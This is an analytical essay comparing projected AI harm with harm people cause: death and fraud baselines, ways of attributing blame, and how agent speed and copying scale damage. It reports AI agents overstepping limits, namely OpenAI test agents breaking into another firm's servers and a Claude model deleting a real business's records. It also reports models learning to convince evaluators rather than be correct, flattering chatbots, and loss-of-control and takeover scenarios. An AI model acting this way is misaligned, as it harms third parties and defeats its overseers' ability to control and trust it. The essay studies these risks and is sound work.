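# Will AI Cause More Harm Than People Do Once It Matches Them on Most Tasks?

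## What is being compared and how harm is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn from data to do work that used to need a person, such as translating a contract, reading an X-ray or writing software. They also cause harm. Criminals use them for fraud and break-ins, chatbots give bad advice, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's servers without being told to. Wars, crimes and accidents that don't involve AI still cause far more harm. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether this will still be true once AI can do most of what people can.

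Some expect AI to overtake people as a source of harm, because software acts faster than people and many copies of it can run at once and act together. Others answer that people will still set the goals, hold the resources and supply the physical means, so the scale of harm will still depend on human choices. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "more harm" and "AI caused it" each have at least three meanings.

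### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI will cause more harm than people can be read in three ways, any one of which can be true while the others are false. The mildest, the share reading, is that AI accounts for a growing share of each year's harm, and eventually for more than half. The total reading is that the world suffers more harm with AI than it would have without it. The worst-event reading is that the largest possible single disaster becomes larger.

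Suppose people do all the driving, nursing and bookkeeping in a country, and their mistakes cause 100 units of harm a year. AI then takes over 80% of this work and causes half as much harm per task. People still do the other 20% and cause 20 units of harm a year, while AI causes 40. AI now causes two-thirds of the harm, but the total has fallen by 40%, from 100 units to 60.

| | People do all the work | AI does 80% of it | AI does 80%, and there is twice as much work |
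|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from people | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Harm from AI | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Total harm | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| AI's share | 0% | 67% | 67% |

I included the last column because people tend to use more labour when it is cheap. If the amount of work doubles, total harm rises above its starting level, even though the average task is safer and AI's share is unchanged.

More generally, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work and causes *r* times as much harm per task as a person, its share of the harm is *fr* / (1 − *f* + *fr*). This share passes one half when *f* exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*). Even an AI ten times safer than people (*r* = 0.1) causes most of the accidents once it does more than about 91% of the work. So if AI takes over most jobs, the share reading is nearly true by arithmetic for accidents, which is no cause for alarm by itself. Deliberate harm depends instead on how many attempts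 there are and how well they succeed, not on how much ordinary work gets done.

To illustrate the worst-event reading, suppose the country with 60 units of yearly harm also faces a one in fifty chance each year of a disaster that only AI makes possible, and that this disaster would cause 3,000 units of harm. On average, it adds 60 units a year, which brings the total to 120, above the 100 of the world without AI. But the country has about an 82% chance of going ten years without the disaster, so most ten-year records would show 60 units a year and look like a success. Short records are misleading when a few extreme events account for much of the total, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed.

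Harm also has no common unit. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly causes" consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. There is no agreed rate for converting one of these into another, so the result of a comparison can depend on whether harm is counted in deaths or in dollars.

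### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

A chatbot answers a question, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, singled out agents in its preliminary report in July because they can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop".

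Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It does not require malice or consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can arise. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

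Two definitions of loss of control are in current use, and some events meet only one of them. The UN panel's September statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, applies the term wherever people cannot dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported. His remark fits the panel's definition but not the stricter one, because OpenAI did stop its agents.

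Both groups name roughly the same three conditions for harm: a harmful goal or tendency, the capability to act on it, and surroundings that allow it. This matters for the comparison with people because a firm can remove the third condition without removing the other two.

### Four kinds of harm

Human-only harm is harm that people cause without AI playing a material part, such as a stabbing, a drunk driver's crash or an accountant's mistake. Human-directed AI harm, or misuse, is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, such as a telephone scam with a cloned voice. Undirected AI harm occurs when an AI system does something that no developer, operator or user asked for, either by mistake or because it is pursuing an unintended goal. Systemic harm arises from many people, institutions and AI systems interacting, with no single act as its cause, as would happen if there were so much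 generated text that voters could not tell true reports from false ones.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, according to who or what bears primary responsibility. They also warn that many of the more than 1,600 risks in an existing catalogue fit no single category. Chatbots that flatter their users are an example. The UN panel links such flattery to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. This harm is undirected because no user or developer asked for it. But in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a researcher at Cambridge, objects to the panel's phrase that chatbots "have developed" the habit. He argues that training strengthened the tendency and executives released the product anyway.

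Carelessness is also a borderline case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats organisational failure and competitive pressure as pathways separate from both misuse and misaligned systems. If a firm skips its safety tests because a rival is about to launch, people have made that decision, but they did not intend the harm that follows.

Misuse is the biggest problem in comparing harm from AI with harm from people, because it involves both. In The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio distinguishes misuse from harm that AI causes alone, speaking of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". Two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same figures if one counts misuse as AI harm and the other counts it as human harm.

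### One deletion, three counts

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a retailer gives an agent access to the firm's cloud storage and tells it to cut costs. The agent finds a large archive that nobody has opened for a year and deletes it. The archive belongs to a supplier that shares the storage under an old contract, and the supplier loses records worth $2 million. According to the Hindustan Times, something similar happened during a security test, when Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

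The nearest-cause rule assigns harm to whoever or whatever acted last before the damage. That was the agent, so AI's account shows $2 million.

The intent rule attributes harm to whoever intended it. The manager meant to save money, so the loss counts as an accident and is attributed to no one. Small changes to the story would change that. *The AI risk repository (2024)*, a catalogue that sorts risks by cause, counts an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and it allows the cause to be an AI system or a person. If the agent's log showed that it had identified the files as the supplier's, predicted the loss and deleted them anyway to lower the bill, the $2 million loss would be attributed to AI. If the manager had deliberately directed the agent at the supplier's archive, the loss would count as misuse and be attributed to people. An outsider who sees only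 the empty folder cannot tell which of these happened.

The counterfactual rule compares what happened with what would have happened without AI. Suppose the manager would otherwise have hired a contractor, who had a one in four chance of making the same mistake. The expected loss without AI is $0.5 million, so AI added $1.5 million. If the contractor had been certain to make the mistake, AI would have added nothing. Bengio and colleagues use the same logic for what they call marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

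The rules can also be applied to a whole year of harm. In an imaginary year with 100 units of harm, 40 come from deliberate violence without AI, 30 from scams in which AI systems wrote and sent the messages at criminals' request, and 30 from accidents caused by AI agents. In this example, without AI, the scammers would have stolen half as much, and human workers would have caused a third as much accidental damage.

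| Rule | People | AI | On neither account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cause | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Intent | 70 | 0 | 30 (accidents) |
| Counterfactual | 65 (would have happened anyway) | 35 (added by AI) | 0 |

AI causes more harm than people only in the top row. But the bottom row supports the total reading, because the world suffers 100 units of harm with AI and would have suffered 65 without it.

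Salvaggio's wider complaint is that the people who design and deploy AI systems have been disappearing from descriptions of them, a habit of thought that also underlies the nearest-cause rule. In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the UN panel's definition of July 2026 doesn't mention objectives. The objection is fair as far as blame goes, because the nearest-cause rule traces harm only to the agent, not to the manager who let it delete files or the company that trained it. Johnson (2026) reported in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that legal responsibility for AI harm was a central topic at the UN's first summit on AI governance. Companies, investigators and critics still dispute how to divide the blame for the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

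A rule that attributes every action of an AI system to its makers settles the forecast in advance, because AI could then never cause more harm than people, even if agents wrecked the world's banks on their own initiative. A usable rule has to leave both answers possible. The total reading compares the world with one without AI, so it needs the counterfactual rule. The share reading usually attributes harm to its nearest cause, and anyone who states it ought to say so. Intent is mostly useful for distinguishing misuse from undirected harm.

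### What "matches people on most tasks" means

The claim is about what happens after AI reaches a certain level, and the level is vague in three respects.

"Most tasks" may cover only cognitive tasks, meaning work with information such as analysis, writing and programming, or it may include physical ones too. Artificial general intelligence is usually defined, including by Bengio and colleagues, as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to change a tyre. The leading systems have improved greatly on written tests. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that the best models answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science problems, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The best models in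 December score at least that high on both tests. The panel still listed interaction with physical systems among AI's weaknesses.

AI may be compared with an average worker or an expert. The choice can matter a great deal for harm, because the average worker cannot write a computer virus. Current systems beat many experts on well-defined questions, but their abilities are uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues called these abilities "jagged" because the systems did well on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks. In November, the World Internet Conference still said only that some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task.

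Finally, a task is only part of a job. Salvaggio cites a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The UN panel reports that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. It adds that capabilities have improved since. It also cites a finding that agents can complete certain software tasks of a length that doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would have doubled about once more since July. AI developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, but they still employ programmers.

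As of late 2026, the leading AI systems perform at expert level on many cognitive tasks, especially in mathematics, science and software. They remain below that level in physical work and do not yet reliably replace a person across a whole job.

### Why present damage does not settle it

Current evidence can do little to settle a claim of the form "once AI can do this, harm will exceed that". If AI does little damage now, supporters of the claim can reply that the condition has been only partly met. If AI does a lot of damage now, sceptics can reply that companies are still learning to secure a new product. The UN panel itself gives the sceptics some support. In its September statement, the panel's "default interpretation" of the break-in by OpenAI's agents is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which companies know how to fix. The panel worries more that current training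 methods can give agents goals of their own, which better security would not remove.

The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and it does not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. In February, Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up into loss of control. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since it may arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform.

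Present evidence can test the separate steps of each argument. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating the steps for extreme outcomes, because a failure has to start, spread, get past the safeguards and outlast attempts at recovery, and evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is likewise a weaker result than showing that it could end humanity. Evidence also counts for more in fields where AI is closest to matching people. Agents already work at or near expert level in software and computer security, so evidence from those fields comes closer to testing the claim than evidence from farming or construction, where AI still does little of the work.

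## How much harm people cause without AI

In an ordinary year, people deliberately kill about 650,000 others, mostly in murders and wars. Adding deaths from road crashes, unsafe medical care, polluted air and tobacco brings the figure to nearly 20 million. The number of deaths AI would have to exceed can vary thirtyfold, depending on which of these causes are included.

### Deliberate killing

Murder kills more people than war in most years. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that 458,000 people died by intentional homicide in 2021, an exceptionally bad year. The usual range is 400,000 to 450,000. The homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). With a world population of 8.2 billion, the 2024 rate amounts to about 420,000 deaths a year.

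Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). About 153,000 died in conflicts with a state on at least one side, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Governments and armed groups killed another 76,500 in one-sided attacks on civilians. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed 14,500. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same data and reaches nearly the same total, but its abstract gives more than 255,000. The three categories add up to 244,000, so the lower figure is probably right.

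Whether civilian deaths in conflict are rising or falling depends on how they are counted. Uppsala's figure for one-sided killing of civilians rose more than fivefold in 2025, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. But the UN Statistics Division reports that civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23%, to 37,163. The UN count includes only directly documented deaths, and monitors probably reached few of the victims in El Fasher.

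Terrorism is a small part of deliberate killing. It caused 5,582 deaths in 2025, the fewest since 2007, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Deaths in the West nearly quadrupled, but only to 57. Many terrorist attacks also fit Uppsala's definition of one-sided violence, so adding the two figures would count some deaths twice.

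Homicide and organised violence together account for about 665,000 deaths, or 650,000 without the cartel fighting, which police may also record as murder. The total excludes suicide, which killed about 727,000 people in 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate. It includes some deaths in which AI played a part, which cannot be separated out because the war figures do not show whether software helped to pick a target or steer a drone.

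### Accidents and side effects

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). That is more than murder and war killed combined, though hardly any of the drivers meant to hurt anyone. In *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* (2026), McGee compares the more than 3,000 people who die on the roads each day with the number killed by the actions of AI agents, which on a given day is almost certainly zero. He leaves out military uses of AI and suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

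Global figures don't separate crashes caused by drunkenness or speeding from those caused by a moment's inattention or a badly built road. The WHO's estimate that unsafe care causes more than 3 million deaths a year likewise combines deaths from reckless treatment with deaths from mistakes that a careful doctor could make.

The largest death tolls are side effects of things people do for other reasons. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight deaths worldwide. Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.9 million, and household smoke, mostly from cooking and heating, for 2.8 million. Some of the particles are desert dust or smoke from natural fires, so people did not cause all of these deaths. A UN report of December 2025 linked nine million deaths a year to pollution-related diseases, though the headline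 of Down To Earth's *Air pollution killing nine million a year as warming worsens air quality* attributes them all to air pollution.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Over 1.6 million of them are non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. It is debatable whether the other 5.4 million died from harm done by others. They chose to smoke, but companies sold them an addictive product, and many started as teenagers.

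| What counts as harm | Deaths a year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and organised violence | 0.65 million | 0.65 million |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 1.8 million |
| Unsafe medical care | 3 million | 4.8 million |
| Air pollution | 7.9 million | 12.7 million |
| Tobacco | 7 million | 19.7 million |

The running total is rough because the figures come from different years and some deaths appear in more than one row. A smoker in a polluted city who dies of lung disease may be counted twice.

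A fair comparison matches each kind of AI harm with its human counterpart. Misuse resembles murder and fraud, because someone intends the harm. An agent's mistakes resemble crashes and medical errors. Systemic harm resembles pollution, where millions of ordinary decisions add up to harm that nobody chose. Comparing every death linked to AI with murders alone would make AI look far too harmful, while comparing only deliberate AI-assisted killings with the full 20 million would make it look far too safe.

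The amount of harm people cause without AI also changes over time. Road deaths per person fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. If this decline continues, AI's share of harm could rise without AI doing any more damage.

### Money lost to fraud

Stolen money is harder to count than deaths. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, up from $4.2 billion in 2020. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of the losses to fake investments and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. Americans aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

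These are only the losses that victims reported to the FBI. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates the true American loss at $148.2 billion, more than seven times as much. The Federation puts fraud carried out with AI at $6.3 billion, equal to about 4% of that sum, so as far as anyone has detected, people still cause nearly all of the loss without AI.

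Worldwide figures are much less reliable. The police organisation INTERPOL cites an estimate of $442 billion a year from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit that surveys the public. A year earlier, the alliance's figure was $1.03 trillion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* concludes that the measures are worthless, and the alliance's surveys partly support this. Its *Global Scams on the Rise* reported that 23% of adults had lost money to scams, while its *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026) put the share at 9%. A change in the questions or the sample seems likelier than a real fall of that size in one year. The American estimate is also hard to reconcile with the worldwide one, since together they would mean that Americans, about 4% of the world's people, suffer a third of the world's losses.

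Without AI, people cause somewhere between tens of billions and several hundred billion dollars in financial losses a year. A $20 billion rise in AI fraud would double the losses reported to the FBI but fall within the margin of error of the global estimates.

### Why a few wars account for most of the dead

Of the 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, one, the war between Russia and Ukraine, caused 62% of the world's battle deaths. Wars vary so much in size that an average says little about them, and statisticians often describe such heavy-tailed distributions with a power law. For wars that kill at least *m* people, the chance that a given war kills more than *x* is

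(*m* / *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, so a smaller *a* means more huge wars. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted this formula to wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found an *a* of about 0.53 for wars with at least 7,000 battle deaths. If we round *a* to 0.5, a war a hundred times larger is ten times rarer. If human height followed the same rule and the shortest person were a metre tall, one person in ten would be taller than 100 metres. Among wars with at least 7,000 battle deaths, one in ten would kill more than 700,000 people, and one in a hundred would kill more than 70 million.

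In a typical set of 100 such wars, the largest would kill about 70 million people, the second largest 17.5 million, the tenth 700,000 and the fiftieth 28,000. All 100 would kill about 114 million, with the largest accounting for 61% of the deaths and the 90 smallest together for about 5%.

Wars in the record killed an average of more than 1.1 million people each, but leaving out the largest war lowers that average to about 450,000. For any *a* below 1, the formula has no finite average, because sooner or later a new war kills more people than all the earlier ones combined. The number of people alive limits how many a real war can kill, but that limit is far above any death toll in the record.

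### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the long run. By Pinker's figures, war killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people a year during the Second World War and fewer than one in the early 2000s. Pinker credited stronger states, trade, democracy and a change in moral attitudes. If the argument is right, the harm people cause without AI is falling, and so is the risk of the worst wars.

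In reply, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined wars over some 2,000 years in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), limiting the possible deaths in any war to the world's population. They concluded that the true average size of large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the record contains so few of the largest ones. Wars that killed more than 10 million people were about a century apart on average, so seventy years without one is weak evidence of a change.

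Clauset reached a similar result in 2018 with a much smaller and better-documented set of 95 wars. He simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, and long quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual. The current quiet period would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could confirm a trend.

A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose a war with at least 7,000 battle deaths starts every four years and follows the formula above. Each war would then have about a 2% chance of exceeding the 16.6 million battle deaths that Clauset's data give for the Second World War. Over eighty years, there would be 20 such wars and about a two in three chance that none exceeded that toll, even if people had become no more peaceful.

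The political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied separately how often wars start and how far they escalate, which Pinker's critics had mostly treated together. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that the rate at which states started conflicts with each other fell only after the Cold War ended, which fits poorly with a theory of steady moral progress. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. On this view, peace since 1945 owes much to the chance that no war escalated out of control.

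Pinker replied to Taleb that the book had discussed power laws and had never ruled out another enormous war. Its case also rests on causes, such as the spread of democracy, and on other kinds of violence, such as murder. No single murderer can noticeably change the world total, so a 14% fall in the homicide rate over nine years is much easier to trust than a fall in war deaths.

For war, the critics have the stronger statistical argument, but they have shown only that the record is too short to establish a decline, not that the risk is unchanged. Events since Pinker wrote have not strengthened the case for a decline. Rustad reports that there were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021. The 2025 toll was about 1.9 per 100,000 people, well above the rate in the early 2000s but still a tiny fraction of the rate in the 1940s.

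### The world wars and killing by states

Estimates of deaths, including civilians, run from about 15 million to 22 million for the First World War and from about 50 million to 85 million for the Second. Much of the uncertainty about the Second World War comes from poor records in China and the Soviet Union, and from disagreement over how many deaths from hunger and disease to attribute to the war.

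Governments also killed people outside battle on a similar scale. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino estimated that mass killings in the twentieth century killed between 60 million and 150 million people. R. J. Rummel, who studied "democide", his term for murder by government, first estimated 169 million victims from 1900 to 1987. He later raised his estimate to 262 million for the whole century. These totals and those for the world wars both include the Holocaust and other wartime massacres, so adding them together would count many people twice.

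Part of Rummel's increase came from reclassifying deaths that were already known. He had at first left out the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 because he regarded it as the result of disastrous policy. After reading new evidence about what Mao Zedong knew, he decided that the famine was deliberate and added 38 million deaths to his total for the century, more than the toll of the First World War. Counts of accidental and intentional AI harm will also depend on judgments about intent, though on a smaller scale.

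### How much one person can do

Weapons have greatly increased the damage a single attacker can do. In 2016 a man with knives killed 19 people at a care home in Sagamihara, Japan. A gunman with rifles killed 60 in Las Vegas in 2017. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995, and the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed 2,977, or about 157 each. The twelve men aboard the bomber over Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000.

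The Hiroshima figure is misleading on its own, because about 130,000 people worked on the project that built the bomb. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed roughly one person for each of those workers. A few people could do so much damage only because a large organisation had first built the bomb and agreed to give it to them.

A small group can do great economic damage with software. In 2000 a student in Manila released the ILOVEYOU worm, a program that emailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book, and it did billions of dollars of damage within days. In 2017 a unit of Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion and later charged six Russian officers. No group that small has used software to kill people on a similar scale.

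Far more people could do great damage than ever try. The biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people had the skills and access needed to assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence. If one in a million of them wanted to cause a pandemic in any given year, there would be about one attempt every 33 years. With 30 million such people and the same rate of bad intentions, there would be about 30 attempts a year. The real rate of bad intentions is unknown, and it may well be different among people with these skills. Years of training screen out many unstable people, and those who finish have a career to lose. Most murderers also want to kill a particular person, and a pandemic is poorly suited to that. Larger plots need accomplices, who may reveal them.

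The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo got past most of these obstacles. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near and wanted to bring it about. The group had thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists. Its first attempts, with biological weapons, failed. Its cultures of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin did not produce a usable poison. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a strain meant for animal vaccines and nobody became seriously ill.

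Aum then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and built a plant to produce tonnes of it, but the plant never worked properly. When the leaders learned in March 1995 that a police raid was coming, their chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch. On March 20, five members carried it onto Tokyo subway trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrella tips. The attack killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured about 5,800. A purer batch and a better way of spreading it could have killed many more. Aum had the intent, the money and years of freedom from police attention, but lacked the practical skill to make and deliver the weapon. This is only one case, but it is the best-documented example of a group that wanted to cause mass death and fell short because it lacked that skill.

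Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and no state has used one in war since August 1945. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked sunlight. States have had the skill and the means to fight such a war for decades, but fear of retaliation, a strong taboo and the need for several people to carry out an order have so far prevented it.

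Luck has also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Eighty years is also a short record for judging the risk of nuclear war, as it is for great wars.

### Three thresholds

The yardstick for the share reading is the toll of an ordinary year, and for the worst-event reading it is the largest disaster people have caused. The total reading has no such threshold, since any net addition to harm would confirm it. Comparison with a bad year is a useful check on all three, because an AI disaster might look unprecedented beside 2025 and still do less harm than people did in 1942.

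Historians have no reliable yearly death counts for the Second World War. But 50 to 85 million deaths over six years average 8 to 14 million a year, so the worst year must have been at least that deadly. Tobacco and polluted air now kill about as many people each year as the war did in an average year, by the highest estimate. The table's death figures therefore cover only deliberate killing and war. Its money column covers fraud and cyberattacks.

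| Threshold | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | About 650,000 | $21 billion reported to the FBI; perhaps $442 billion worldwide |
| Worst year on record | At least 8 to 14 million, during the Second World War | 2025, the highest total reported to the FBI |
| Worst single event | 50 to 85 million, the Second World War | About $10 billion, NotPetya |

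## The argument from speed, copying and coordination

Most of the argument that AI will overtake people as a source of harm does not depend on AI systems being misaligned, because enough fast agents could cause that much harm through ordinary mistakes. Misalignment matters only in the parts where AI systems turn against people.

### A formula for yearly harm

The expected harm from agents in a year is the product of five quantities:

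expected yearly harm = agents × tasks per agent × chance that a task goes harmfully wrong × share not stopped in time × average damage

One million agents that each do 100 tasks a day would do 36.5 billion tasks a year. If one task in ten million goes harmfully wrong, they would make 3,650 harmful errors a year. If people or safety software stop 90% of these in time, and the other 365 do $1 million of damage each, the total is $365 million a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but agents with this error rate would be very careful, each working for about 274 years on average before making a harmful error.

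Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, which is 57 times as much, and fraud worldwide cost an estimated $442 billion, about 1,200 times as much. Fraud is not the ideal comparison for accidents, but figures for it are at least available. The table shows how much each term would have to rise to pass these totals if the other four stayed the same.

| Term | Starting value | To pass $20.9 billion | To pass $442 billion |
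|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 million | 57 million | 1.2 billion |
| Tasks per agent per day | 100 | 5,700 | 121,000 |
| Chance of a harmful error | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Share not stopped in time | 10% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Average damage | $1 million | $57 million | $1.2 billion |

The share not stopped can rise only tenfold, to 100%, which would bring the damage to $3.65 billion. But the terms multiply, so the damage would pass the FBI's total if all five rose by a factor of just 2.25. The gap is larger for deaths. If each of the 365 events killed one person, the toll would have to grow almost 1,800 times to match deaths from murder and organised violence.

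*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measured how quickly the number of agents that available chips could run was growing. If the number of agents grew at that pace and nothing else changed, the damage in the example would pass $20.9 billion in less than three years and $442 billion in less than five. Better reliability could cancel out this growth only if the rate of unstopped errors fell by 78% every year.

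The terms also affect one another. A bank would not let an unreliable agent move money, but it might let a reliable one make $10 million transfers, so the average damage can rise as the error rate falls. More agents also make checking harder. The agents in the example finish 100 million tasks a day. A person who checks one task a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so checking everything would take about 208,000 people.

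A large result from this formula would support the share reading but not settle the total reading, which also depends on how much harm people would have done in the same work. If people would have made ten times as many harmful errors, with the same safeguards and the same damage per error, using agents prevented about $3.3 billion in damage.

### Speed

An agent's mistake can be worse than a person's simply because more happens before anyone reacts:

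damage before a response = action rate × response time

Suppose a clerk misreads an instruction and starts deleting the wrong files, six a minute. If a supervisor notices after ten minutes, 60 files are gone. An AI agent with the same misunderstanding, deleting 100 files a second, would delete 60,000 in that time. To limit the agent to 60 files, the supervisor would have to step in within 0.6 seconds.

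Something like this happened on American stock exchanges in 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The software was not AI and had no goals of its own.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared people in charge of fast machines to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can brake. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator. People can criticise what the machine does, but their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant".

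An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients' muscles work but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense what position they are in. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene, its makers had better be quite sure they have given it the right purpose.

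Speed does the most damage where actions are hard to reverse and nobody has set a limit in advance. A company with good backups can restore 60,000 deleted files almost as easily as 60, but it cannot take back a published secret and often cannot recover a payment. Limits can be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, and a storage system could refuse to delete more than 100 files without a person's approval.

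### Copying

A surgeon takes more than ten years to train, and the next surgeon takes just as long. A developer trains an AI model once and can then run as many copies as its computers can hold.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out in 2022 how many that might be, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10^30 operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a combined

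10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 317 million years. In other words, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer operations, and their number could reach billions.

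The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy. Karnofsky took both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that was meant to set rough bounds. If running a copy takes 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, the number of copies falls to about 32 million. If training also takes only 10^28 operations, it falls to about 320,000. So if human-level AI takes less computation to train, it arrives sooner, but the computers that trained it can run fewer copies.

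Some of the other simplifications make the estimate too low. If the developer finished training in three months, its training computers could run four times as many copies at once. The developer could also rent more computers for as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run.

Later estimates start from real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models process. The next step was to convert tokens into workers, and the answer varied enormously with the method:

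- A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. By this measure, GPT-5 did the work of about 80 million people.
- On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million people.
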